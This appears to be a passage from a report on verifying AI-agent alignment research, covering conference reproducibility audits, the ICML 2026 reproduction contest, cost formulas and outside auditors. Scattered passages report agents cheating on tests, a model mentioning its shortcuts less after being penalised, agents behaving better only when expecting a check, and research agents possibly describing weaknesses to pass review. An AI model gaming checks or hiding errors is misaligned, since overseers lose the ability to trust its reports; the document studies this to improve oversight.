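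Limits on time or resources were the most common obstacle, preventing a full reproduction of 68 results in 27 of the 36 papers. (These are not the same 68 as above, since some of them ran successfully at a reduced scale and six led to requests.) The time limit would be a serious problem for alignment experiments. In Anthropic's August study, training alone took about half an hour per method, so a STAI-X check would have ended before anyone could score the model.

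After human review, the conference raised 20 issues with authors, covering ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, including nine from a single paper whose authors listed scripts in the checklist but did not upload them. The rest involved faulty code, errors during the run or missing data. Dong and colleagues do not report how many of the agents' requests the human reviewers rejected, so it is unclear how much human review improved the result.

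### Why a closed issue did not always mean a reproduced result

Reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues. All ten teams updated their code, four added data and two revised their manuscripts. The issues closed in different ways:

| What supported the closure | Issues |
|---|---|
| The agents ran the code successfully | 9 |
| The agents confirmed that the missing code was now there | 6 |
| A reviewer overruled the agents without another reply from the authors | 2 |
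| The authors gave further explanations, which a reviewer checked | 3 |

In the six cases of missing code, the agents could not fully reproduce the result because the run was too long or needed inputs they didn't have. Each issue was still closed because the authors had supplied what the conference asked for.

The reviewers overruled the agents for two reasons. One reviewer found that a calculation the agents had reported as missing was elsewhere in the code. Another confirmed that a figure showing running times could be redrawn from the authors' saved measurements, and decided that the conference did not require anyone to repeat all the timings.

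"All issues closed" therefore means that the authors had satisfied every request. Readers can learn little from it about the 113 results that never prompted a request, because the code for 68 of them had failed to run. A conference that publishes such a figure should also publish how many results someone reproduced in full.

Reviewers and authors could fix small problems quickly in the discussion thread. In one case, a reviewer asked an author which configuration and label files belonged to a demonstration. The author answered within six hours, the reviewer ran the demonstration with minor adjustments, and the issue closed within 15 hours of the question.

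### How the checklist changed the agents' judgement

Dong and colleagues also tested whether the checklist made a difference. They had agents audit the 39 results in the ten papers that had received issues, three times with the completed checklist and three times with a blank one. The agents judged that authors needed to act in 58.1% of assessments with the completed checklist and 71.8% with the blank one. The three repeats with the blank checklist produced 28, 29 and 27 such judgments, compared with 22, 25 and 21 with the completed one.

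Making fewer requests is not necessarily better, because nobody established which of the 39 results needed action. The records show that the checklist helped in some cases and did harm in one. For one paper, the authors had warned that the first stage would take six to ten hours. All three agents with the checklist skipped that stage, went straight to the later analysis and found that its script was missing.

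For another paper, the authors' checklist said to assemble a table from saved results. All three agents with the checklist did so without rerunning the experiments, and so missed that the code that generated the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper. An agent with a blank checklist found the mismatch by tracing the numbers further back.

Declarations can also lead to extra requests. One paper promised a script for calculating the values in a figure but did not include it. All three agents with the checklist asked for the script. An agent without the checklist also noticed that the script was missing but decided it was not essential.

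### An open contest over ICML papers

The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions covered far more papers with much less human review. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran the contest with alphaXiv from 15 July to 2 August. Participants chose a paper, had a coding agent test its claims, and published a logbook of the commands, results and simplifications. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The project had extracted 35,908 claims from those papers.

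An automated judge gave a verdict on each claim in a logbook, under rules published by Hugging Face (2026):

| Verdict | What the logbook had to show | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A full reproduction of the claim | 2 |
| Falsified | A full test that contradicts the claim | 2 |
| Toy | A test at reduced scale or scope, such as a subset of the data or a far weaker model | 1 |
| Inconclusive | None of these | 0 |

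"Reproduction" had a broad meaning here. If a paper had no usable code, the agent had to write it. Participants could also replace a commercial model with a similar open one and still earn full points, as long as they documented the change and the model was not the paper's contribution. This substitution makes sense for a paper about agent software, but alignment findings are often about how a particular model behaves, so testing a different model would be a replication rather than a reproduction.

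The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%, and a full reproduction of 266 papers (12%). A separate audit of the same conference used a different standard and had worse results. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the company SAI finished checking 105 of the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight.

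The contest found real errors. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, code whose loss function (the quantity training minimises) differed from the one in the paper's theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes inputs equally long. Some of the authors the organisers contacted confirmed the findings and began corrections.

Other findings were wrong. Dong and colleagues report one case in which an agent's reproduction had compared running times in different units, so the organisers withdrew the claim that the paper's result was incorrect. A person could have spotted this mistake in minutes, but participants published their logbooks without the kind of human approval that STAI-X required before it contacted an author.

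### Points, prizes and small tests

Awarding the same points for a falsified claim as for a verified one was a good rule, because it gave participants no reason to prefer agreeing with the paper. But the scoring also rewarded volume. ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, had 352 logbooks that counted, or more than 18 per day of the contest. A commenter who rebuilt the leaderboard from public data calculated that these had earned 3,805 of a possible 3,884 points. One person could hardly have examined that many experiments carefully.

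Some points also took little work to earn. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations marked all six claims taken from a paper on relational reasoning as falsified. The agent ran no model, used only the paper's own tables and figures, and finished in seconds. One claim was that performance on a group of tasks drops by 45%, but the drop calculated in the logbook was 35%. Such arithmetic is worth checking and correcting, but performance still fell under the logbook's calculation, so the falsification concerns only the size of the effect.

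Reduced tests could be even further from the original claim. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an ICML paper on honesty in models trained by reinforcement learning, claims that a coding task with hidden tests can induce deceptive behaviour during training. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, describes an experiment for this paper that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five maths problems and compared the lengths of its right and wrong answers. The participant estimated that the logbook would earn two points for toy-scale results. The experiment didn't train a model or give one an opportunity to deceive, so it could not have tested the paper's claim about deception at any scale.

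The organisers tried to discourage toy tests. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for participants' agents, told the agents to run a full-scale experiment wherever feasible. An agent that used a toy test had to label it as such and explain what had prevented a larger test. It also had to publish its scripts, logs and intermediate files.

The main prizes were $2,000 and $1,000 in computing credits, and the organisers reviewed the winners' logbooks themselves. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), only the two $500 special prizes, for the best human-guided reproduction and the best negative result, required a public record of the agent's session. Other participants could leave that record out, so a reader of their logbooks might not see how many attempts an agent made before it got the published result.

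### Why independent teams disagreed

Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the 2,226 papers. The commenter on ProCreations' post counted 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Someone else's agent had verified 142 of ProCreations' 267 falsified claims.

One dispute concerned a mathematical result that depends on a parameter, α. ProCreations' agent tested α = 2/3, an endpoint that the paper's statement includes, and found that the result fails there. Another participant's agent found that the result held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5. It also found a failure at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own conclusion, and according to the commenter, the verdict field describes the logbook rather than the paper.

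A single language model, GLM-5.2, was the judge, and it did not have to reconcile the two logbooks. The 23% of papers with a falsified or contested claim is therefore a poor estimate of the share of ICML papers that contain errors. Human reviewers can still use the conflicts to decide where to look. In the dispute about α, a reviewer could see from one line of the paper that the endpoint matters. A future contest could ask each team to run the other's test before either verdict became final.

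### How the three checks compare

The MLSys process was closer to that of STAI-X. Dong and colleagues, citing Juncheng Yang's August 2026 report on the deployment, say that authors fixed or explained the problems the agent found, and that the agent then checked their responses. For some papers, the agent read the authors' training logs instead of repeating the full training. This saves a lot of computation, but the agent may miss a mistake or a faked run if the log doesn't show it.

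| | STAI-X | MLSys | ICML Open Reproductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' part | Declare what should reproduce, then answer and repair | Answer and repair | None required, though organisers contacted some authors |
| Human review | Every request, figure and closure | Not stated by Dong and colleagues | Prize winners and some disputed findings |
| Known false alarms | At least one report of missing code | Not stated by Dong and colleagues | Several falsifications, including the one with mismatched units |

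Neither STAI-X nor the ICML contest has a measured false-alarm rate. The repairs at STAI-X can't be used to estimate one, because an author whose publication is on hold may find it easier to add an unnecessary file than to argue. The rate can be measured by having researchers review the agent's findings, as Iversen, Nasri and colleagues did in an audit outside these conferences, *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Eleven machine learning researchers reviewed 120 of their agent's findings and judged 1.7% incorrect.

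A conference could have outsiders review a random sample of its requests in the same way. It would also need a sample of the results that prompted no request, because the mismatched threshold at STAI-X was found only when an agent worked without the authors' checklist.

### When the author is also an agent

STAI-X designed its process for human authors who know things that their files don't show. The separation between evidence and request would work just as well for a paper by a research agent. The authors' declarations are most open to abuse, because they can excuse a failed check. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automated assistant evaluated authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist. Its evaluations became more favourable when researchers rewrote the explanations without changing the manuscripts. A research agent trained to get papers accepted could learn to describe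 every weakness as a known limitation.

The operator's records offer some protection, because software could fill in the script, command and running time from the trajectory so that the research agent never writes those entries. The conference could then accept a limitation only with separate evidence, such as a logged running time or a licence that forbids sharing the data. It should rarely accept "We no longer have the file" from a lab that can save everything. The conference could also repeat some checks with a blank checklist to catch problems that the declared route avoids.

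A research agent could reply to questions within seconds, but only from its saved notes. The conference can still test any statement about what the code does, whoever makes it, but it can't test statements about the author's intent in the same way. In the invented example with the missing square root, the author confirmed that she meant to report 0.80 and 0.60, but an agent in her place might confirm whichever values would close the issue. A write-up frozen before the experiment, like those in Anthropic's August study, would at least show which measure the agent had planned to use.

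Human approval is the hardest part to scale up. STAI-X raised 20 issues for 36 papers. At that rate, the 1,601 methods in the August study would produce about 890 issues, and someone would have to approve and later close each one. People could approve every issue for the few methods that a lab intends to announce or use, and review a random sample of the rest.

A contest like the one at ICML requires no answers from the author, which makes it easier to apply to agents' work if the lab releases its files. Outsiders would also choose the checking agents, so the lab could not pick a lenient one. But someone who understands the research would first have to specify what evidence counts for each claim. For a claim that training makes a model less deceptive, the minimum evidence might come from training the model and testing it in a situation where it has a reason to lie.

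## What checking costs and how to choose what to check

An AI agent can check a machine learning paper for tens of dollars in model fees and computing time, while a student's check of an economics paper costs a few hundred dollars in wages. But somebody has to review the agent's report. At $150 an hour, the rate for human researchers in Anthropic's August study, an hour of review costs more than a typical automated check.

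### What journals pay

Vilhuber and colleagues give no cost per paper for the AEA's checks, but their staffing figures allow a rough estimate. Around 2021, 15 to 20 students checked packages in a given week, each for up to ten hours at $13.45 an hour. If they had all worked ten hours every week of the year, they would have worked 7,800 to 10,400 hours in total. The lab handled 415 manuscripts in a year, so each manuscript would have taken about 19 to 25 hours, or $250 to $340 in wages, including any second round of checks.

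The full cost is higher because these wages don't include pay for the data editor, his assistant or the graduate students who supervise. Two parts of Cornell also donate all the computing time and waive the graduate students' tuition, according to the AEA Data Editor.

*The Economics of Research Reproducibility* (Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon, 2022) estimates that verifying a paper takes ten hours on average, based on the experience of cascad, the French certification agency. Access to a new commercial or administrative dataset adds about $5,600. One service for ten leading economics journals would cost an estimated $365 per paper, because several papers can use the same dataset. A later version, *The Economics of Computational Reproducibility* (Hurlin, Colliard and Pérignon, 2024), finds that coordination among journals could halve the cost of verification. Hurlin and Pérignon founded cascad,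 so they have an interest in showing that checks are affordable. In 2022, cascad was free to users because French research institutions paid for it.

Checkers of alignment research by agents could make similar savings. The August study tested all its methods for one kind of misbehaviour on the same benchmarks, so a checker could set up the tests once and use them for about 160 methods.

Checking a paper takes much longer when the team finds major errors. According to the supplement to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, about half of the volunteer teams worked on their paper for 5 to 20 days, but 8% worked for more than 100. The teams that took this long had typically found major errors and then had to go back and forth with the original authors.

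Checking also takes time. A package typically spends 10 to 14 days with an AEA student, and the median paper takes four to six weeks to reach full acceptance. In *Practical Training in Reproducible Methods for Undergraduates*, Vilhuber, Sachdev and Nizard propose that university classes check packages from a shared pool within two to three months, which would save wages but take longer. The August agents made more than 150 attempts on deception in 48 hours, and at that rate they could make over 1,000 more in two weeks. Holding every attempt for two weeks would stop the search, whereas holding only the winner would just delay its release.

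The monetary value of authors' time is harder to estimate, but few authors share their data and code when they don't have to. From 2010 to 2020, the *Journal of Financial Economics* encouraged sharing without requiring it, and authors shared data and code for only 67 of 1,347 papers. Colliard and colleagues infer that for most authors the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Sharing takes time, helps competitors write the next paper and makes mistakes easier to find. Agents could save a lab most of that time, but the lab would still be helping its rivals and exposing its errors.

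### What an agent's check costs

Dong and colleagues, who ran the STAI-X checks, report their agents' token use but not its price. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge for them. Repeat audits of the ten papers with issues used an average of 25.13 million tokens per paper. Reassessing a paper after its authors replied used 13.09 million.

Salunkhe and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, citing an Anthropic page accessed on 6 September 2026. In their runs, output made up 1.6% of the tokens. At these prices and with the same split, a STAI-X audit would cost about $53 and a reassessment about $28. These are only rough estimates, because STAI-X used a different model, GPT-5.6-Sol. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently read, with listed discounts of 80% to 98% for three of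 the four agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested.

| Cost per paper | AEA's lab | STAI-X |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Roughly 19 to 25 student hours, plus supervision | A person approved every request and closure; hours not measured |
| Author time | Preparing the package and making repairs; hours not measured | A checklist from every team and repairs from ten of 36; hours not measured |
| Delay | 10 to 14 days with a student, four to six weeks to full acceptance | About 40 minutes for an audit and 22 for a reassessment, plus the wait for authors |
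| Computing | Donated by Cornell | About 11 minutes of running commands in the first audit |
| Model fees | None | About $53, plus $28 for a reassessment |

The STAI-X agents used little computing because they could spend at most 30 minutes on each result. Salunkhe and colleagues gave their agents up to 96 GPU-hours per paper, and GPU time at $2 an hour made up 78% of the cost. Their 396 runs cost $4,835 in total:

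| Agent | Cost per run | Share spent on GPU time | Cost per confirmed reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $13.66 | 99% | $50 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $6.17 | 87% | $61 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $10.45 | 77% | $80 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $18.56 | 61% | $80 |
| All four | $12.21 | 78% | $66 |

MiniMax-M2.7 had the cheapest runs, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost less per reproduced result because it succeeded more often. These totals exclude the cost of grading by Claude Sonnet 5 and by the three people who scored the same runs. They also don't measure the cost of finding an error, because most failed runs were the agent's fault or had no clear cause.

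### Checking a result compared with producing it

Repeating the training is cheap for small models. The figures below for the August study use the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour and exclude scoring costs. The study used a newer type of GPU, which may cost somewhat more.

| Work to repeat | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One method, trained once | 0.5 | $1 |
| One method, trained with 16 seeds | 8 | $16 |
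| All 1,601 methods, each trained once | 800 | $1,600 |
| A week-long search on one of the larger models | 16,000 | $32,000 |

Finding the best deception method took about 150 attempts of half an hour each, which cost $150 in GPU time and about $960 for the agents. Retraining the method once uses as much GPU time as training it did the first time, so it costs about $1, or about a thousandth as much as the search.

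The comparison is less favourable when a paper reports one expensive training run. Suppose the original training took 10,000 GPU-hours, or $20,000, and testing the finished model takes one GPU-hour. A checker who has the trained model can confirm its score for $2, but finding out whether the described training produces such a model would cost another $20,000. She could instead try a shorter training run or read the training logs, as the agent at MLSys sometimes did, but she might miss more errors.

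The Econometric Society's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* say that its journals check reproducibility rather than replication because replication usually takes more time and money than a journal can spare. That reasoning does not hold for the August methods, because the GPU time for sixteen new training runs costs less than 10 minutes of a researcher's time. Those runs would show how much of a score was luck.

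### The cost of finding one real error

A checking agent finds some real errors and also raises false alarms, and a person has to review both. The cost per real error found is:

cost per real error = (c + h × [es + (1 − e)f]) ÷ es

Here c is the cost of one automated check and h is the cost of having a person review one flag. The error rate e is the share of results that contain a real error, the detection rate s is the share of those errors that the agent flags, and f is the share of correct results that it flags.

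The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose that 20% of results have errors (e), and that the agent flags 70% of the results with errors (s) and 10% of the correct ones (f). Each check costs $30 (c), and each review of a flagged result costs $300 (h), for two hours at $150 an hour. Out of 100 results, the agent flags 14 of the 20 with errors and 8 of the 80 correct ones. The 100 checks cost $3,000 and the 22 reviews cost $6,600, so each of the 14 errors costs about $686 to find.

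Changing one input at a time shows which matters most:

| Input | Starting value | Cost per error if halved | Cost per error if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of a flag (h) | $300 | $450 | $1,157 |
| Error rate (e) | 20% | $1,114 | $471 |
| Detection rate (s) | 70% | $1,071 | $570 (at 100%, the maximum) |
| Automated check (c) | $30 | $579 | $900 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 10% | $600 | $857 |

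The cost of finding an error depends most on the cost of human review, and only slightly less on the error rate. Even if the automated checks were free, finding one would still cost $471. A checking agent that gives the reviewer a short command demonstrating the fault could therefore save more money than a cheaper agent.

The error rate may vary more than the other inputs. If only 2% of results had errors, the agent would raise seven false alarms for every real error it found, and the cost per error would rise to about $4,500. Checking would then look wasteful because the research was good, but the auditor would still have learned that errors were rare.

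False alarms can also make a thorough tool a poor choice. In the AutoSOTA audit of 96 projects, ReAgent raised 39 flags and found 23 of the 28 faulty projects. At $30 per check and $300 to review each flag, that is about $634 per faulty project found. A competing method found all 28 but flagged 94 projects, so it would have cost about $1,007 per faulty project even if its checks had been free.

The formula assumes that the reviewer always judges a flag correctly. It also leaves out the authors' time, the delay, and the harm from errors that the agent misses. That harm differs greatly between a discarded attempt and a method that a lab is about to use.

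### What a random audit can find

An auditor who can't check everything can draw a random sample. If she checks n results, and a person reviews every flag, the chance of finding at least one real error is:

chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − es)ⁿ

With the same invented inputs, each check has a 14% chance of finding an error, so 20 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.86²⁰). They would cost about $1,920 on average, including the reviews. If the error rate were 2%, the auditor would need 213 checks for the same 95% chance.

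If 20 checks find no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 20%, provided the agent detects 70% of errors. If it detects only 35%, she can rule out only error rates above about 40%. She therefore needs to measure the detection rate, for example by planting known errors, before she can say much about a lab's work.

A random sample shows whether errors are common but is unlikely to catch any particular one. If the auditor drew 20 of the 1,601 August methods, she would have a 1.2% chance of picking a given method and a less than 1% chance of catching an error in it. She would probably not check the method that the lab wanted to announce.

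### Choosing by consequence

To see which results deserve a check, it helps to know what a reader gains from one. Colliard and colleagues express the benefit a reader expects from a paper as:

expected benefit = πv − (1 − π)(1 − p)(1 − ρ)w

A paper is correct with probability π. If it is wrong, the journal's check stops it with probability p, and a later replication exposes it with probability ρ. If neither happens, the paper does harm w. The check therefore prevents an expected loss of (1 − π) × p × (1 − ρ) × w.

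Here 1 − π is the error rate e from the previous formula, and p is the detection rate s. With the invented inputs, a check costs $96 on average, including reviews, and has a 14% chance of finding an error. It pays for itself if (1 − ρ)w is more than $686. A lab would lose far more than that if it built a faulty method into a production model, but far less if it kept a bad score for an attempt that nobody uses.

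The formula also gives higher priority to results that nobody else is likely to test. Many researchers can try a published method on an open model, so ρ may be fairly high. Outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model, so an error in that test could go unnoticed for much longer.

Extreme results reproduced less often in the finance audit by Pérignon and colleagues, so the best-scoring methods may also have a higher e. If so, checking them is more likely to reveal an error.

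The AEA already varies its checks by type of paper. The AEA Data Editor's *Preparing Replication Packages for 2026 AEA Papers and Proceedings* (2026) says that these conference papers will get a more limited check than peer-reviewed articles. Authors must still follow the full data and code policy and fix any errors that readers find later. The AEA also saves money by not running Refine on papers it will soon reject.

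Convenience is a poor guide to which experiments to check. Among the volunteer teams that checked economics and political science papers, about a quarter chose their paper partly because its code ran quickly, and a fifth partly because of the size of its replication package. An auditor who chose alignment experiments this way would skip the ones on large models, whose results probably matter most for real systems.

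Checking only the most consequential results has weaknesses as well. The lab can predict which results the auditor will check and take care only with those. The auditor can't estimate the error rate for the rest, and she will miss any good method that the agents abandoned because of a faulty test.

She could combine the two approaches. For the August study, she might check the ten methods reported as best and, after the lab had frozen its files, draw 20 more at random from the other 1,591. With the invented inputs, the 30 checks would cost about $2,900 and produce six or seven flags for people to review. Checking all 1,601 methods would cost about $154,000 and take one reviewer more than four months.

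For expensive training runs, she could also vary how thoroughly she checks. Suppose rescoring saved answers costs $5 and detects 30% of errors, while retraining costs $1,000 and detects 70%. With the other inputs unchanged, rescoring costs $783 per error found and retraining costs about $7,600. Rescoring is better for screening many results, but it misses most errors, so a lab should pay for retraining before it relies on a method in a production model.

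### Whether audits deter carelessness

Audits can also improve work that is never checked, if the prospect of a check makes authors more careful. Colliard and colleagues expect this because an exposed error damages a researcher's reputation, but they do not measure the effect.

The strength of the effect depends on the odds of getting caught. Suppose that a lab saves an amount G by releasing a flawed result without checking it carefully. The auditor checks a share a of the lab's results, detects a flaw with probability s, and can impose a penalty P. A lab that cares only about the money will take more care if:

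a × s × P > G

If the auditor checks one result in 20 and detects 70% of the errors in those she checks, the lab has a 3.5% chance of getting caught, and to deter the lab, the penalty has to be about 29 times what it saved. If she checks every result the lab announces, the penalty only has to be about 1.4 times what it saved.

A lab that releases many results is easier to catch than those odds suggest. In the example with a 20% error rate, a sample of 20 would almost certainly expose the lab, though it would probably miss any given error. But the penalty should depend on the estimated error rate, because 20 checks would have about a 25% chance of finding an error even at a lab with errors in 2% of its results.

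A penalty doesn't affect the agent directly, because its session has usually ended before an audit begins. It can change the agent's work only through the lab, which could rerun promising methods before other agents build on them, improve its monitors, or stop rewarding agents for lucky scores. The penalty is still a useful deterrent because the lab controls most of the conditions that led to cheating in Anthropic's two studies.

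The lab could also pass the penalty on to the agent by lowering its reward whenever an audit finds an error. But that would give the agent as much reason to hide errors as to avoid them. In Google's small training run, the model mentioned its shortcuts less often after a similar penalty was introduced. A lab that trains on audit results should keep some checks out of the training to tell whether the agent is making fewer errors or has only become better at passing audits.

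Just telling agents about audits might change how they behave, much as mentioning a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating in peralice's tests. If agents behave better only when they expect a check, the auditor should choose her sample after the work is done, so that neither the agents nor the lab can predict which results she will check.

Deterrence is weaker if authors can avoid the auditor. In the model by Colliard and colleagues, an author can submit a paper to only one journal at a time but a reader can subscribe to several, so journals compete harder for authors than for readers. They can attract authors by asking less of them. In the data from the *Journal of Financial Economics*, senior and highly cited authors were no more reluctant to share than others, which suggests that strict journals may lose fewer authors than they fear. An AI lab doesn't need a journal, so an audit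 will deter it only if readers give less weight to results that no outsider has checked.

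## Who could check alignment research by AI agents, and on what terms

Checkers can deter careless work only if they can see the evidence and act on what they find. They also need to be independent enough for outsiders to believe them. A team or monitor inside the lab, a journal or conference, or an outside auditor could check agents' alignment research, but none currently meets all three conditions.

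### Inside the lab, at a journal or from outside

A checker inside the lab has the best access. Anthropic's monitors could read the August agents' code and stop a method before training. For one of its risk reports, the company gave a Claude model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that the review took 24 minutes and that the model began by stating its conflict of interest. Few outsiders would get that much access, but the lab chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and could ignore its answer.

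Journal editors don't work for the lab in that role, and they can reject its papers. However, they usually see only what the authors submit, and the lab can publish on its own website instead.

An outside auditor's position depends on the terms she negotiates. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic gave METR access through its programming interface (API) for ten business days and could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

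METR got better terms in a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. They could still redact non-public information or leave the pilot without anyone outside knowing. METR says its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

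METR's later work at Anthropic shows both what an auditor can achieve and how little of that work readers may see. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Publishing this disagreement shows some independence. But in the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

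| Checker | Independence | Access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or monitor inside the lab | Weak, because the lab appoints it | Potentially everything | Can block a method if the lab lets it |
| Journal or conference | Fairly strong, if editors with conflicts step aside | What the authors submit | Can refuse publication |
| Outside auditor | Depends on payment, editing rights and the need for future access | What the lab agrees to show | Can publish its findings, within the agreement |

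In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and industry. They also suggest standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they may have a stake in these proposals.

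Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, with Level 1 corresponding to the best current practice. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. At present, an auditor who asks a lab for every run of an experiment may be unable to prove that she received them all.

The three checkers work better together. A monitor can screen every attempt, an outside auditor can test the few results the lab wants to use, and a journal can publish the verdict. The lab would have to agree in advance to wait for the check and to let the auditor say publicly if it pulls out.

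Someone has to start the process, though. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, may request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so at the time of writing.

### The Alignment Journal's rules and plans

The Alignment Journal is an obvious place to publish such verdicts, but it has no plan to rerun code. Its launch announcement set some policies, while earlier posts by its organisers only made proposals:

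| Subject | Policy at launch | Earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | Encouraged but not required. Reviewers consider how easy the work is to reproduce | No reruns |
| Choosing reviewers | Researchers can volunteer to review a listed paper | A language model suggests candidates |
| Paying reviewers | Not mentioned | Roughly $500 to $2,000 per review |
| AI in the review process | Not mentioned | A tool looks for errors that an editor can verify. Reviewers see an AI report after filing their own |
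| AI use by authors and reviewers | Not mentioned | Allowed, if reviewers disclose it and everyone answers for their own claims |
| Appeals | The full board of senior editors decides | Undecided |

The error finder would come closer to verification than the other proposed tools. It would look for factual mistakes, faulty mathematics and unreliable inferences in the manuscript, but it could not check whether a score of 15% came from the code. At first, the editor would treat its findings only as advice. If it proved accurate, the journal might automatically return flagged papers to their authors, who could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems.

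The organisers cite a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which each of 22,977 submissions received an AI review, at under $1 per paper. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews better than human ones at finding technical errors, but only 13.8% of reviewers said an AI review had changed their evaluation. Inexpensive AI reviews can add useful criticism, but these did not test the experiments.

The journal could probably afford to do more. Its organisers thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. An automated audit like those at STAI-X, plus two hours of human review, would cost about $350.

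The journal's scope is a bigger obstacle. It turns away training recipes that rest mainly on their scores, and it wants claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A paper might qualify if it explained why a kind of training reduces deception and tested the explanation on several models.

The launch policy welcomes refutations of published results, so a checker who disproved an important claim might have somewhere to publish. Under an earlier proposal, each accepted paper would appear with a "reviewer abstract" describing its strengths and weaknesses, but authors who objected to the wording could withdraw the paper, and the journal would then publish nothing. A lab could use this rule to keep a critical verdict out of the journal.

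The journal also has to manage conflicts of interest. One senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind, and one member of the advisory board works at OpenAI. Advisers can agree to hear complaints against editors as ombudsmen, which should help if the adviser has no stake in the case.

### Checks after publication

Other researchers can check a paper after publication without the lab's permission. The main established route is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as an invitation to reproduce published papers and became an official track of the NeurIPS conference in 2026.

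NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to be accepted first by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that reviews submissions all year. A committee then lightly reviews whether the study suits the NeurIPS track. The track accepts confirmations, partial replications and failed replications, and welcomes work on automated checking tools and the reproducibility of AI agents. It strongly recommends that researchers share their own code but doesn't require it.

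The target must be a paper published at a top machine learning conference or journal in 2025 or later, so a checker could not use this route for a report that appears only on a lab's website. She also has no power over the original paper, and her findings may appear long after other people have started to use the method.

In *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) propose linking the check more directly to the paper. Any independent group could submit a report to the journal that published the paper. The report would list the claims checked, compare the results, and give the hardware, software, random seeds and acceptable tolerance. Peer reviewers would judge the evidence without running anything themselves, and the original paper would receive a badge if the report was successful.

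Each paper could have one badge for a rerun of the authors' code and another for a result reproduced with new code written from the paper's description. An agent's rewrite or translation of the authors' code would not earn the second badge. Reports of failure would also go through review, and the original authors could respond. The journal would link confirmed failures to the paper.

The limit of two badges is meant to spread checkers across more papers, but one successful check is weak evidence, as the conflicting results in the ICML contest showed. López-Moreno and colleagues say that later contradictory evidence could lead to a new evaluation, which is essential if only the first check counts.

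Their plan also gives no badge for partial verification. This keeps the badge's meaning simple but suits alignment research badly, because outsiders can often repeat a model's evaluation without being able to repeat its training. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, which announced the new track, argues that reproducibility is not a yes-or-no matter. A report that grades each claim separately would let a checker publish what she could confirm.

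The badge system is still a proposal. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest a trial in which researchers verify five to ten papers over six months. They want people to do the checking for now, because people can be held accountable for their work. If checks by agents become reliable, those would get a separate label.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety results should remain provisional until they survive attempts to break them, and that third-party audits should earn at least as much reward as original discoveries. This would be sensible for results that labs rely on, but if it were applied to all 1,601 methods in the August study, most of the effort would go to methods that nobody intends to use.

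### How economists check confidential data

Economists have had to verify results from tax records, pension files and company data that they can't publish. The American Economic Association asks authors whether they can give a private copy of such data to its data editor or another designated checker. Authors who can't publish the data must normally publish their code, document the data's source, keep the data and code for at least five years after publication, and give reasonable help to people who try to replicate the work.

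If the owner can't release the data, a certified third party may be able to run the code inside the secure facility that holds the data and bring out only a report. If that isn't possible either, someone can check the documents and read the code without running it.

Seibold (2023), in *Data and Replication Policies in Economics*, describes a documents-only check of his own paper, which used data from the German State Pension Fund to study why so many Germans retire at the normal retirement age. The data editor's report covered contact with the data providers and listed the programs with their results and datasets. The editor also asked Seibold to supply some missing datasets.

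This check could show that code existed for the results and that the route to the data was real, but not that the code produced the published numbers. Only Seibold had tested that, by rerunning the analysis at the pension fund. A third party could have done the same if the fund had let her in.

### Closed models

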